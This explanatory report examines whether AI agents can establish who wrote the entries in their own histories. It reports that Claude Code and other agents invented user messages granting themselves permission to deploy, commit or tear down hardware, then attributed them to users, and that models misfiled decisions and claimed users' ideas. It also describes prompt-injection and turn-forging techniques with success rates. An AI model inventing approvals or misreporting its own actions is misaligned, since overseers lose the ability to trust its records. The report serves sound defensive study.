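# How reliably AI agents can audit the provenance of their past inputs

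## What an agent knows about its own past

An AI agent is a large language model joined to software that lets it act. At each step it takes an action, such as reading a web page, editing a file or sending a payment, and uses the result to choose the next one. A run can last hundreds of steps, and its record contains messages, tool results, summaries and saved notes. When something goes wrong, the person responsible may ask the agent to use this record to establish an item's provenance: where the text came from, who or what wrote it, and what happened to it on the way. Bookkeepers and system administrators often answer such questions, but an agent is in a weaker position because its model keeps no memory between steps. Everything it can report about its past comes from text that other software has just supplied.

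### How the past reaches the model

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. Continuity comes from the harness, the ordinary software around the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for all the code that runs between model calls. This code executes tools, shortens the history, reads and writes saved notes, and assembles the context, which is all the text the model is given for its next call.

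Shah and Kathrotia distinguish the context from three other places that can hold an agent's state. The session history is the full transcript of one run, which the harness keeps outside the model's input. Persistent memory holds notes that survive from one run to another. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, web pages or bank accounts. On an agent's fiftieth step, the model works from whatever version of the first forty-nine the harness sends it. If the harness also offers a tool for looking up the full session history, the result is added to the context as more text.

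The harness stores the conversation as turns, each a message labeled as coming from the user, the model or a tool, but the model receives a single continuous stream of text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how role tags divide that stream by marking which party each stretch of text is supposed to come from. The tags also indicate how much authority the text has. System instructions outrank the user's messages, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as instructions.

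A role tag records how the harness filed a text but doesn't identify who wrote it. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains, for example, that the interface to Claude models puts tool results inside user messages. A web page fetched by a tool can therefore be labeled "user", and only the type of its content block distinguishes it from words a person typed.

The context is also usually smaller than the record. Compaction replaces older parts of the context with a shorter summary, which may omit important details. Developers can also have old tool results cleared, an option described in Anthropic's *Context editing*. The model's reasoning, the working text it produces before an answer or an action, is especially short-lived. With older Claude models, the API strips all earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives that is not a tool result. With newer Claude models, it keeps the reasoning by default.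 Young, on the forum LessWrong, found that DeepSeek's documentation describes the same stripping and that the open models Qwen and Nemotron do it too, though commenters pointed out settings that preserve the reasoning.

When an owner audits an agent whose model discards old reasoning, asking "why did you do that?" removes the reasoning behind the act. The agent then has to reconstruct its motives from turns that the owner can also read. The developer's own log may not supply the missing reasoning either, because Anthropic returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form, with at most a readable summary written by a different model.

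### Who may write the history

In most set-ups, the application that stores an agent's history can also invent it. Anthropic's Messages API, through which software calls the Claude models, is stateless by default, so the developer sends the whole conversation with every request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", and its sample code includes a greeting that the developer wrote as Claude's turn. OpenAI likewise calls each text generation request "independent and stateless". The sample in its *Conversation state* is a knock-knock joke in which the developer has typed the model's line, "Who's there?"

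The large providers also offer to keep the history on their own servers. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default. Google's newer interface stores exchanges with its Gemini models by default, for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier, but developers can send the full history themselves instead. Anthropic's equivalent, still in beta, expires five minutes after the last request. While it lasts, such a copy is useful to an auditor because it is held outside the company that runs the agent. But it doesn't prove who wrote each message. A developer can supply up to 20 items when creating a stored OpenAI conversation, including turns in the assistant role, and OpenAI's *Create a conversation* describes messages in that role only as "presumed to have been generated by the model".

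Prefill is text in the model's own turn that the model did not generate. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for the opening of a reply that the developer writes and the model then continues. Claude models after version 4.5 reject requests that include this. They still accept invented assistant turns earlier in the conversation, which are the kind of prefill that matters to an agent examining its past.

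One recent restriction limits the developer's freedom to edit the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API for the newest Claude models ties each block of reasoning to everything before it: the system prompt, the tool definitions and every earlier message. If a developer changes any of these and then sends the block back, the API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, drops the reasoning and lets the request through. In a support article of the same title, Anthropic says the restriction is meant to prevent distillation, which is training another model on Claude's output. A user could get Claude to print reasoning that Anthropic encrypts by editing the conversation before a reasoning block. The check covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts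 created since August 31, 2026.

As a by-product, the check makes it harder to alter a history partway through a run, but it does not detect a turn that was false when the developer first sent it. Anyone willing to discard the reasoning can still edit the history. Anthropic prescribes this for removing secrets, personal data and injected text. The developer deletes the passage and every reasoning block after its first appearance, and the model continues without them.

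### A payment of 4,800 euros

In an invented example, a small company uses a purchasing agent that can read supplier websites, exchange messages with the owner and send bank transfers. The agent pays 4,800 euros to an account the company has never paid before. Five of the 60 entries in the record of the run relate to the payment.

| Entry | Filed as | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | User turn | An instruction to phone before paying any new account |
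| 31 | Tool result | A supplier's web page with an instruction embedded in it |
| 40 | Compaction summary | A shortened account of what came before |
| 47 | User turn | "Approved, pay it" |
| 48 | Model turn, tool call | The payment of 4,800 euros |

The owner sees the bank statement and asks the agent: who told you to pay?

The agent could quickly answer "you did, in entry 47", and that may be correct, but it would be relying on a label. By the time of the payment, the model may also have been reading entry 40 in place of the first 39 entries, and entry 40 may or may not have included the rule about phoning.

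### Four questions inside one

*Origin* means who wrote a text. The record labels entry 47 only as "user". The owner or a colleague at the owner's desk could have typed the message, a script could have sent it, or the agent itself could have produced it.

A text has *integrity* if it is unchanged since its author finished it. Suppose the owner wrote "Approved, pay it once you have phoned them" in entry 47, and someone or something then cut the last five words. The entry's origin is still genuine, but it now reads as permission to pay without the phone call the owner required.

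*Completeness* means that nothing is missing from the record. All 60 entries could be authentic and unaltered even if another message, in which the owner withdrew the approval, has disappeared. Inspecting the surviving entries one at a time may not expose the gap, so the agent also needs evidence beyond them, such as a trustworthy count or a second copy of the record.

*Influence* is whether a text caused the action. Entry 47 comes directly before the payment, but that is weak evidence of influence, since the instruction embedded in entry 31 may have set the agent on its course much earlier. The natural counterfactual test is whether the agent would still have paid if the entry had been absent. This test can mislead too. If entries 31 and 47 were each enough to cause the payment, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the test wrongly finds that neither had any influence.

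The first three questions are about the record, whereas influence is about what the model did with it. Even a flawless log may not show what influenced the model, and the cause may lie outside the text the model is logged as receiving. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the cache where a server stores intermediate computations to avoid repeating them. In 25 of the 63 cases audited, cached state from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision, although the request did not contain the discarded text.

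### Who can spoil the answer

An outsider can put text into an agent's context without access to the company's systems, because the agent reads web pages and emails as part of its job. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. In Ye and colleagues' account, low-ranking content takes on the authority of a higher-ranking role. Shah and Kathrotia describe a web agent that read one manipulated product page, saved the injected instructions to its memory and later recalled them on other websites, bypassing permission checks. An outsider can also try to mislead a later inquiry into where the text came from, for example by adding "source: accounts department, verified" to a page. Shah and Kathrotia list fake provenance text among the attacks possible without access to the harness.

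A person with write access to the stored history, such as the developer, an employee with database rights or an intruder with a stolen password, can alter it more easily. Many edits are innocent, like the removal of secrets that Anthropic provides for, and an edited request has the same form as an untouched one. Shah and Kathrotia's design does not cover a compromised harness or an operator who can rewrite the audit store. That is a large exclusion for the owner of the purchasing agent, since an employee who wanted to hide a fraudulent payment might have this access.

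The harness can also damage the record by accident. Shah and Kathrotia sort the faults by what happens when text moves between stores: the harness admits content without checking it, rewrites it with losses, or restores an earlier state only in part. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a fault in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept executing tasks with less and less access to its reasons for starting them, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests. Anthropic took over a week to find the root cause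 and fixed the bug on April 10.

Finally, there is the agent's own account of who wrote a message. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) asked for the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude Code listed them, then generated a message saying that the errors were intentional and that it should deploy, and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied that Dwyer had written the message. Young and a colleague saw related behaviour while Claude Code was monitoring training runs unattended. It generated messages that began with "Human:" and then acted on them, in some cases changing how it did the monitoring. A commenter on the same page described an invented approval to commit code. When the user objected that they had never typed it, Claude agreed at once that the message was not the user's. Both replies are weak evidence of who wrote the messages,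 since the first contradicted the user, who knew, and the second came only after the user had said who hadn't written it.

It is unclear which component fails in such cases. Dwyer at first blamed the harness for labelling the model's internal text as the user's. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer added that readers had reported similar behaviour with other interfaces and models, often when a conversation neared the context limit. These reports come from users who happened to notice the failure, so they show that it occurs but not how often. An agent can also make its record inaccurate without inventing a user turn. In a case from O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship So I Asked It Why*, a model proposed deferring two code review concerns unless the user wanted them fixed now, and in the same response it filed both as deferred. Anyone reading the work item later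 would find a decision that the user never made.

Entry 47 could have come from any of four sources. The owner may have typed it and forgotten. An employee may have added it after the transfer, to cover for it. The harness may have put the wrong role label on a sentence from a supplier's email. Or the agent may have written its own permission while the instruction from entry 31 was still in its context. In each case, the agent now reading the record would see the same three words under the same label.

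## How a model judges who wrote the text it reads

The harness filed entry 47 under "user", but models often misread such labels. Before a conversation reaches the model, software converts it into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and marks each boundary between turns with a special token, followed by an ordinary token naming the role. In modern formats a message cannot contain a real special token, because the software breaks any imitation into ordinary fragments. A model could therefore find the label of any passage by going back to the last real boundary and reading the role after it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, prove that a network with only two layers can follow this rule, yet far larger commercial models don't follow it reliably.

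They attribute this to ordinary training, which doesn't require the rule. In a normal conversation, text under a user tag reads like a request, and text under a tool tag looks like a web page or a data file. A model that goes by the wording therefore gets the role right almost as often as one that goes by the boundary. The two methods give different answers only in unusual cases, such as when a user-like sentence appears inside a tool result.

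### What role probes measure

Ye and colleagues, who explain prompt injection as role confusion, wanted to find out which cue determines the role a model internally assigns to text, before the model writes anything. They built role probes, which are simple linear classifiers that read the model's activations at each token. To train them, they wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Only the tags differed, so the probes could learn only the trace a tag leaves in the activations. In real conversations, style and tag go together, so a probe trained on them would also learn what users and tools usually sound like. For each token, a trained probe outputs five probabilities, one per role. A high value for "reasoning", for example, means that the model represents the token as part of its own thinking.

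They then applied the probe for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, while the user's text scored 3% and the assistant's 5%. With every tag removed, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text, so the user tags made almost no difference. Because the probe had learned from tags alone, its response to style suggests that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way.

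That is one conversation, but Ye and colleagues tested user text from 200 real conversations on four open models. When they put tool tags around text that users had written, it still scored between 76% and 88% as user text, and never more than 20% as tool output.

These probe readings are also consistent with how the models behave. In one set of attacks, a user message included text that imitated the model's reasoning and argued for complying with a harmful request. Removing the model's characteristic style while keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since openly absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. The imitations scored 79% as reasoning on the probes, compared with 68% for the models' genuine reasoning.

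A second experiment is closer to the purchasing agent's situation. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file by hiding a command in a web page. They kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered as least user-like and 70% of the time when it registered as most user-like. Stating in plain text that the command came from the user tended to make it register as more user-like. False provenance text on a supplier's page can therefore mislead the model as soon as it reads the page.

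Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested an adapted role probe on two other open models and found a weaker link between role confusion and successful attacks. They measured the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, with 0.5 being chance level. For successful attacks it was 0.82 on one model and 0.80 on the other, and for failed attacks it was 0.63 and 0.76. These results support the association, but the study is not a direct replication because its probe measured resemblance to system text rather than user text.

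### Asking the model who sent a message

Most investigators can't read a model's activations, so they will ask the model who wrote the text. Edelman and colleagues tried this by ending a conversation with a yes-or-no question about whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. In some conversations, the message's wording was typical of a different role from the one on its label. In others, the wording didn't suggest any role, but the text imitated the markers between turns.

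Misleading wording and imitated markers both often caused errors. Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never misled by wording but failed on imitated markers, while GPT-5.4 had more trouble with the wording. Ye and colleagues' emphasis on style therefore looks too narrow, since some models rely heavily on apparent structure. The results also changed with the phrasing of the question, so the ranking of individual models deserves little weight.

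Edelman and colleagues trained one version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to ignore misleading wording and another to ignore imitated markers, then tested both on held-out examples. Training a model to ignore one false cue did little to help it ignore the other.

| Share of correct answers | Original model | Trained on misleading wording | Trained on imitated markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
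| Misleading wording | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

The paper's most important result for an audit came from asking two open models "Did I send this to you?" about passages in tool results. The models named the wrong source exactly when the passage was part of an injection that had also fooled them into acting. Their answers therefore accurately reflected how they had read the passage, but were useless for finding out where it came from.

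Even that much depended on the attacker not expecting the question. When the injected text also included instructions for answering questions about sources, one model attributed nearly every injected passage to the tool and the other attributed 75% of them to it. These answers were correct, but the models had still fallen for the injections, so an agent can correctly name the source of a passage that it treated as its owner's instruction.

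Edelman and colleagues got much better results by comparing a role probe's output with the true label, which the software serving the model always has. Their probes caught over 99% of successful injections in the test data with no false alarms. Whoever runs the model could use this check, but a company using a closed model through an API usually can't access the activations the probe needs.

### When the model's own words become the user's

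A model can also make the opposite mistake and take text it generated for a message from the user. Dwyer's January 2026 article describes such a case, in addition to the draft that Claude Code published with its errors. Claude Code failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to rerun it for the missing routes. It then generated the user's reply itself: "That's enough, thanks!" The reply also commented on the prices and said the user would check the other routes manually.

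In April, Dwyer collected examples from other people. In one, Claude generated an instruction to "tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI chip, and afterwards maintained that the user had given it. In another, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as approval.

*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, the LessWrong page where Young described the invented "Human:" messages, includes cases from Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a complaint on the forum of another coding tool, Cursor, describes the same symptom and requests that the agent treat such text in logs, summaries and tool output as plain text.

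Many of the invented messages grant permission to deploy, commit or tear something down. This may be partly a selection effect, because, as Dwyer points out, people notice the fault when the agent has given itself permission to do something bad. One commenter on the LessWrong page worried that an invented permission removes the conflict between obeying the user and taking a shortcut. Either way, the error is a problem for audits, since permissions are often the entries in dispute.

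Models can also claim a user's ideas. *XYEval* (2026), a study of how agents respond to bad advice, examined records of software repair tasks and found that agents sometimes adopted a user's mistaken suggestion and then described it as their own hypothesis. (Whether a model can recognise turns that someone else has inserted under its name is a related but separate problem.)

### Harness or model

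If Dwyer's original theory is right and the harness mislabelled the message, the model is reading the record correctly when it tells the user "you said that". The rival explanation is that the label is right and the model misreads it, because a sentence like "Yes, please commit" sounds like something a user would say. A commenter on the LessWrong page added a reason why a model might generate such a sentence. During its initial training, a language model learns to continue any kind of text, including the user's side of a conversation, and the role tags normally keep it to its own side.

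The raw traffic between harness and model could settle most cases. If the disputed line appears in the server's raw response, the model generated it; otherwise, something else added it. The next request shows which turn the harness put the line in. If the line is in a user turn, the harness mislabelled it. If it is still in the model's turn but the model attributes it to the user, the model misread it. Both faults could occur in one incident. An investigator could also send the same request directly to the model to see whether it repeats the wrong attribution.

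Public reports are mostly screenshots and pasted transcripts, which show how the interface displayed the conversation, so their evidence is circumstantial. Similar failures in other interfaces are some evidence against a bug specific to Claude Code. The "Human:" at the start of some messages is too, since a harness marks user turns with a role field and doesn't need to write out the word. The failures reportedly cluster near the context limit, which fits either a model error or a harness bug, because long inputs may confuse the model, but a harness is also likely to start compacting the history at that point.

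Claude Code assigns the role "user" to a lot of text that no user typed. *F 002 claude user role is not human* (2026) analysed one stored history and found that 86.7% of the events with that role were not plausibly human input. These events included tool results, as well as templates that the harness had inserted by design.

Anthropic does not appear to have explained the invented messages publicly. The Claude Code bug that it did explain, in which the software kept deleting old reasoning, can't have caused Dwyer's first cases because it shipped two months after them. Some later changes reduce the need for the harness to send its own text as user messages. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes a way to add instructions partway through a conversation under the system role rather than as user text. Syraxius, in *[Bugfix][Anthropic] Normalize Claude Code system messages*,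 notes that newer builds of Claude Code now send messages under that role. According to the release notes site claudekit, messages passed from one Claude Code session to another also no longer carry the user's authority, and the receiving session refuses permission requests that arrive this way. These changes should make the role labels more accurate, but a model can still misread them.

### Training on instruction priority

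Developers can reply that models are getting much better at this, because training now teaches them which party to obey. The usual order is system, developer, user, tool. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, defines this order as a procedure that starts with every possible response and goes down the list of roles. At each role, it keeps only the responses that satisfy that role's instructions, unless none would remain, in which case it ignores those instructions. If the owner of the purchasing agent requires a phone call before payment and a web page demands payment without one, the procedure ignores the web page's demand.

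The training tasks are deliberately easy apart from the conflict between instructions, and a short program checks each answer. A second model writes the conflicting lower-priority message, tries it on the model in training and revises it when it fails. The set also includes harmless requests that look forbidden, so that the model can't score well by refusing everything. After this training, GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-priority instruction in an average of 94.1% of cases across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the figure rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. In ordinary chat, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

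Another approach is to make the source of text more obvious. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses "spotlighting" to set untrusted input apart. Researchers have also proposed adding a role signal to every token's internal representation. Edelman and colleagues note that such designs have improved resistance to injections, but that their developers did not test them against imitated markers.

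Recent products have performed well in tests of prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. Defences around the model can account for much of this resistance. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that Opus 4.8 was hijacked 31.5% of the time on its own and 0.5% of the time with safeguards on.

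Edelman and colleagues nevertheless found that Opus 5 accepted injected text as the user's in every trial of a simple test they built, in which some of the tasks were bank transfers. They also used AgentDojo, an established set of injection tests. In a set-up that let the attacker's text into tool results unaltered, Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of AgentDojo's malicious tasks when the real user requested them and 29.7% when the request was injected. The attack failed on Opus 5 in AgentDojo's default format. In another common format, with the special characters in the attack neutralised, injections succeeded 83.6% as often as real requests.

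The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Product tests measure harmful outcomes, and a model can avoid many of those by refusing suspicious requests whoever sends them. Edelman and colleagues compared an injected request with the same request from the user, which isolates the model's judgement about who is speaking. That comparison is the relevant one for entry 47, because an owner approving a payment is not suspicious.

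Training in instruction priority also doesn't guarantee that the official role determines which instruction a model follows. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models conflicting instructions and varied where each instruction appeared, which role carried it and how a text label described it. In tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, the models followed an operator's policy less often when it came first in the real system message than when the same text came first in a user message with a label. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points.

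However, a model's obedience is only an indirect sign of what it has registered. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user over the system message, although its activations encoded which of the two it would follow. Adjusting the activations along that signal raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%.

Laddha and colleagues also found that when two instructions conflicted, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of them mentioned the conflict or hedged about it. The purchasing agent may therefore have had the rule about phoning in its context and paid anyway, without mentioning the conflict anywhere an investigator could find it.

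### Reading entry 47 again

When the agent rereads the transcript, the same kind of model judges who wrote entry 47, using the same cues as before. The message "Approved, pay it" is short, sounds like an owner talking to an assistant and has a user label. Because the wording and label agree, the agent will probably say the owner wrote it, even if someone else or the agent itself did. Asking the agent again, or asking a second copy of the model, will mostly produce the same judgement.

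A role probe wouldn't help with this entry, because it detects mismatches between a text's label and the model's reading of it, and here the two match. It might help with entry 31. If the probe showed that the model read the instruction on the supplier's web page as user text despite its tool label, that would be evidence that the agent had mistaken the instruction for the owner's.

If entry 31 is still in the context when the owner asks who approved the payment, any line in it about how to answer such questions may influence the model's answer. The owner would do better to ask a model that has not been given the web page.

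The agent may be wrong that entry 47 is a user turn, so the owner should have an ordinary program, not a model, print the role field from the stored history. If the field is "assistant", the agent probably approved its own payment and misread its own words. If it is "user", that confirms how the entry is labeled now, but not who wrote it.

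## Whether a model recognises its own earlier turns

The harness labelled entry 48, the payment itself, as the agent's own turn, but that label can be false too. An employee who sent the money by hand could have added the turn to the stored history afterwards to blame the agent, since the API accepts assistant turns that no model wrote. The agent has no memory of whether it made the payment, but it might notice the forgery by comparing the turn with what it would normally write and do.

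Prefill awareness is researchers' term for a model's ability to tell turns it produced from turns that were inserted or edited. Two studies from June 2026 measured it. Some models have it to a degree, but much of what looks like recognition is a reaction to things like odd formatting or objectionable content.

### Forged preferences

If a researcher inserts a turn in which a model plots to seize power and the model disowns it, the model may be rejecting harmful text without having noticed that someone else wrote it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by asking about trivial preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They had GPT-5 write the questions and had 1,527 left after removing duplicates. They put each question to the model in seven phrasings and kept it only if the model chose the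 same option every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, 652 questions passed.

They then tampered with the model's side of the conversation in three ways. In thinking tampering, they inserted the start of a line of reasoning, broke it off mid-sentence and let the model continue. In direct-answer tampering, they did the same with roughly the first 25 words of the reply. In past-round tampering, they inserted a complete earlier answer, and the user then asked for one final choice. A forged entry 48 would be past-round tampering, because the whole turn is false and the model reads it later.

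Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance separately. To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether any of its earlier content had been inserted, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They counted the model as resisting if its final choice went against the inserted text, whether or not it mentioned tampering. The table shows what Opus 4.5 did when the inserted text argued against its usual preference.

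| Kind of tampering | Detected | Detected, but went along with it | Resisted without detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Direct answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Past round | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm on untampered conversations. Wang and colleagues combine the two kinds of error using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of tampered cases that the model flags and the share of untampered cases that it leaves alone. A model that always answers "me" scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Detecting 35% of tampered cases with no false alarms gives (35% + 100%) / 2, or 67.5%.

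The other models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the thinking tampering and 66% of the direct-answer tampering, but it also flagged 2.6% of untampered direct answers and 4.0% of untampered past rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost none of the tampering.

When a model rejects an inserted answer without detecting the tampering, it may invent a history for itself. In one trial, the inserted turn stated a preference for an open-plan office. Opus 4.5 switched to a private nook and, although it had not written the earlier answer, explained, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially."

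The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues used 331 more serious questions about ethics and the pursuit of power. Under thinking tampering, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. After an inserted turn had condemned waking a niece for school, the model gave the sensible answer and apologised for "overthinking it to an absurd degree". In an investigation, such an apology would be more harmful than just failing to detect the forgery, because the agent would be confessing to something it didn't write.

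### What gives a forgery away

In the results above, the tested model had written the forgeries itself, on instruction. When another model reworded them without changing the argument, the odds of flagging them rose almost fivefold for Opus 4.5 and about 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash was no more likely to flag the reworded text. The rewording had little effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference.

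Some models did not flag forged turns even when the style was absurd. Wang and colleagues had the forgeries rewritten in the dialect of a seventeenth-century pirate. Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of them and Sonnet 4.5 flagged nearly all, but DeepSeek V3 accepted every one of 2,076 as its own.

A careful forger can remove stylistic clues by imitating the model's genuine answers. When the forger saw five of these answers before writing, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%. Anyone who can edit an agent's stored history has plenty of genuine turns to imitate.

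The wording of the question also matters. Asking Opus 4.5 whether it had written every word lowered its accuracy. Letting it reason before answering raised its accuracy, and with the strongest prompting it detected 95% of the tampering with its thinking. Its balanced accuracy on past rounds rose from near chance to about 70% when it could reason or was given a description of how such attacks work.

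The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks. Wang and colleagues could not insert text into closed models' hidden reasoning, so they put the reasoning in the visible reply, behind a thinking tag. Of Opus 4.5's explanations for flagging thinking tampering, 97% cited an odd structure, chiefly that tag, which the model rarely writes when answering casual questions. A forger who inserts a complete earlier turn would not need the tag.

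In past-round tampering, the explanations most often mentioned an unfamiliar voice, and half mentioned a contradiction between the earlier and later answers. Entry 48 is a bank transfer, consisting of a name, an account number and an amount, so it has hardly any style, and nothing the agent did afterwards contradicts it.

### Transcripts of agents at work

Wang and colleagues also gave models 500 longer, synthetic transcripts in which an agent did something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research, and asked the models whether they had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 correctly disowned 88%. There were no genuine transcripts for comparison, because it is hard to get a model to misbehave that badly of its own accord. Opus 4.5 may therefore have recognised the forgeries, or it may simply disown any bad behaviour.

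The researchers could make this comparison with harmless transcripts, and they produced 17,835 of them. Some came from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix. In others, an automated auditor had an ordinary chat with the model or gave it an agent's task. Each model then read its own transcripts and transcripts from other models. Claude models were not shown transcripts from other Claude models, which would have been harder to tell from their own. In the table, the plain question is whether the model generated the messages or someone inserted them. The detailed question also includes an explanation of how insertion works and what to look for.

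| Balanced accuracy | Software tasks, plain question | Software tasks, detailed question | Chats, plain question | Chats, detailed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 76.7% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 86.3% | 49.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 58.2% | 74.0% | 72.9% |

Opus 4.5 did well at recognising its own turns in software tasks but was close to guessing in chats, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse. A general sense of their own authorship should work in both settings, so these results suggest that neither model has one.

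Success was one misleading cue for Gemini models and GPT-5.2, which were more likely to claim a software transcript as their own if the fix had worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 made the opposite error, answering "not me" to almost every software transcript, including most of its own successful work.

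Another cue came from the test software. When Inspect, the framework that Wang and colleagues used, reloaded saved transcripts by GPT-5.2, it sometimes added a tag containing an encoded message identifier to the end of each assistant turn. A person checking the transcript in Inspect's viewer wouldn't have seen the tag, but the model received it as text. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags changed its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chats and by about 8 points in the opposite direction on software tasks.

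An owner who loads a saved run into a new session to question the agent about it is doing much the same as Inspect did. If the harness changes the format when it reloads the run, that change may lead the agent to deny that a genuine record is its own. The owner should therefore compare the new raw request with the original before giving the agent's answer any weight.

### Asked and unasked

Models complete different tasks in different ways, which makes it hard to compare them on their own transcripts, so Wang and colleagues also gave 14 models the same 198 conversations. In some versions, they replaced one assistant turn with text from another source. The models rated from 0 to 100 how likely the turn was to have come from a different source than the other assistant turns.

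The researchers scored these ratings by AUROC, as Gupta and Tembey did for their role probe. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen replaced turn gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen original one. Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models scored below the chance level of 0.5, so they tended to rate the original turns as more suspicious.

A score of 0.80 shows that a model is sensitive to a change of author, but not that it recognises its own writing. The original turns came from public collections of conversations, so the tested model had usually written neither version. It only had to notice that one turn didn't match the others, which any careful reader could attempt. A model could also notice a mismatch but fail to locate it. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly rated a turn as suspicious but picked out only one of its 13 sentences,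 when all of them were foreign.

The models rarely mentioned tampering unless asked about it. Wang and colleagues collected 38,808 responses in which models were told simply to continue the conversation, and each model mentioned possible tampering in fewer than 1% of its responses. In one conversation, a user was upset about a Holocaust denier, and the inserted turn was about a programming tool called LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100% when asked, but when told to continue the conversation, it responded to the user's distress and ignored the inserted turn.

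Four of the same researchers had reported similar results in a March forum post, *Prefill awareness*. In it, Africa, Souly and colleagues describe the ability as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous. The fact that an agent works through a record without objecting therefore does not indicate that the record is genuine.

### Disowning harmful answers

An attacker can often get a model to answer a harmful request by writing the first words of a compliant reply and letting the model continue. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested whether models recognise afterwards that something has gone wrong. They tested ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,085 harmful requests.

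After each reply, they asked: "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" A model claims a reply if it says that it meant it. Some models claim nearly everything and others almost nothing, so Nguyen and colleagues compare two claim rates and call the difference the recognition gap:

Δ = P(claim | control) − P(claim | prefill)

The control is the model's reply to the same request without interference. The gap would be 100 percentage points if a model labelled all of its own replies as its own and none of the prefilled ones.

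The main results cover requests where the prefill changed whether the reply was safe. On average, the models claimed 25.3% of the prefilled replies as intended. Qwen3-14B had the largest gap between claim rates for its own replies (86.8%) and prefilled ones (12.7%), at 74.1 percentage points. A low claim rate for prefilled replies does not by itself show recognition. Qwen3-4B claimed only 5.9% of them, but also only 14.2% of its own. Gemma-3-4B claimed prefilled replies more often than its own, by 9.2 points.

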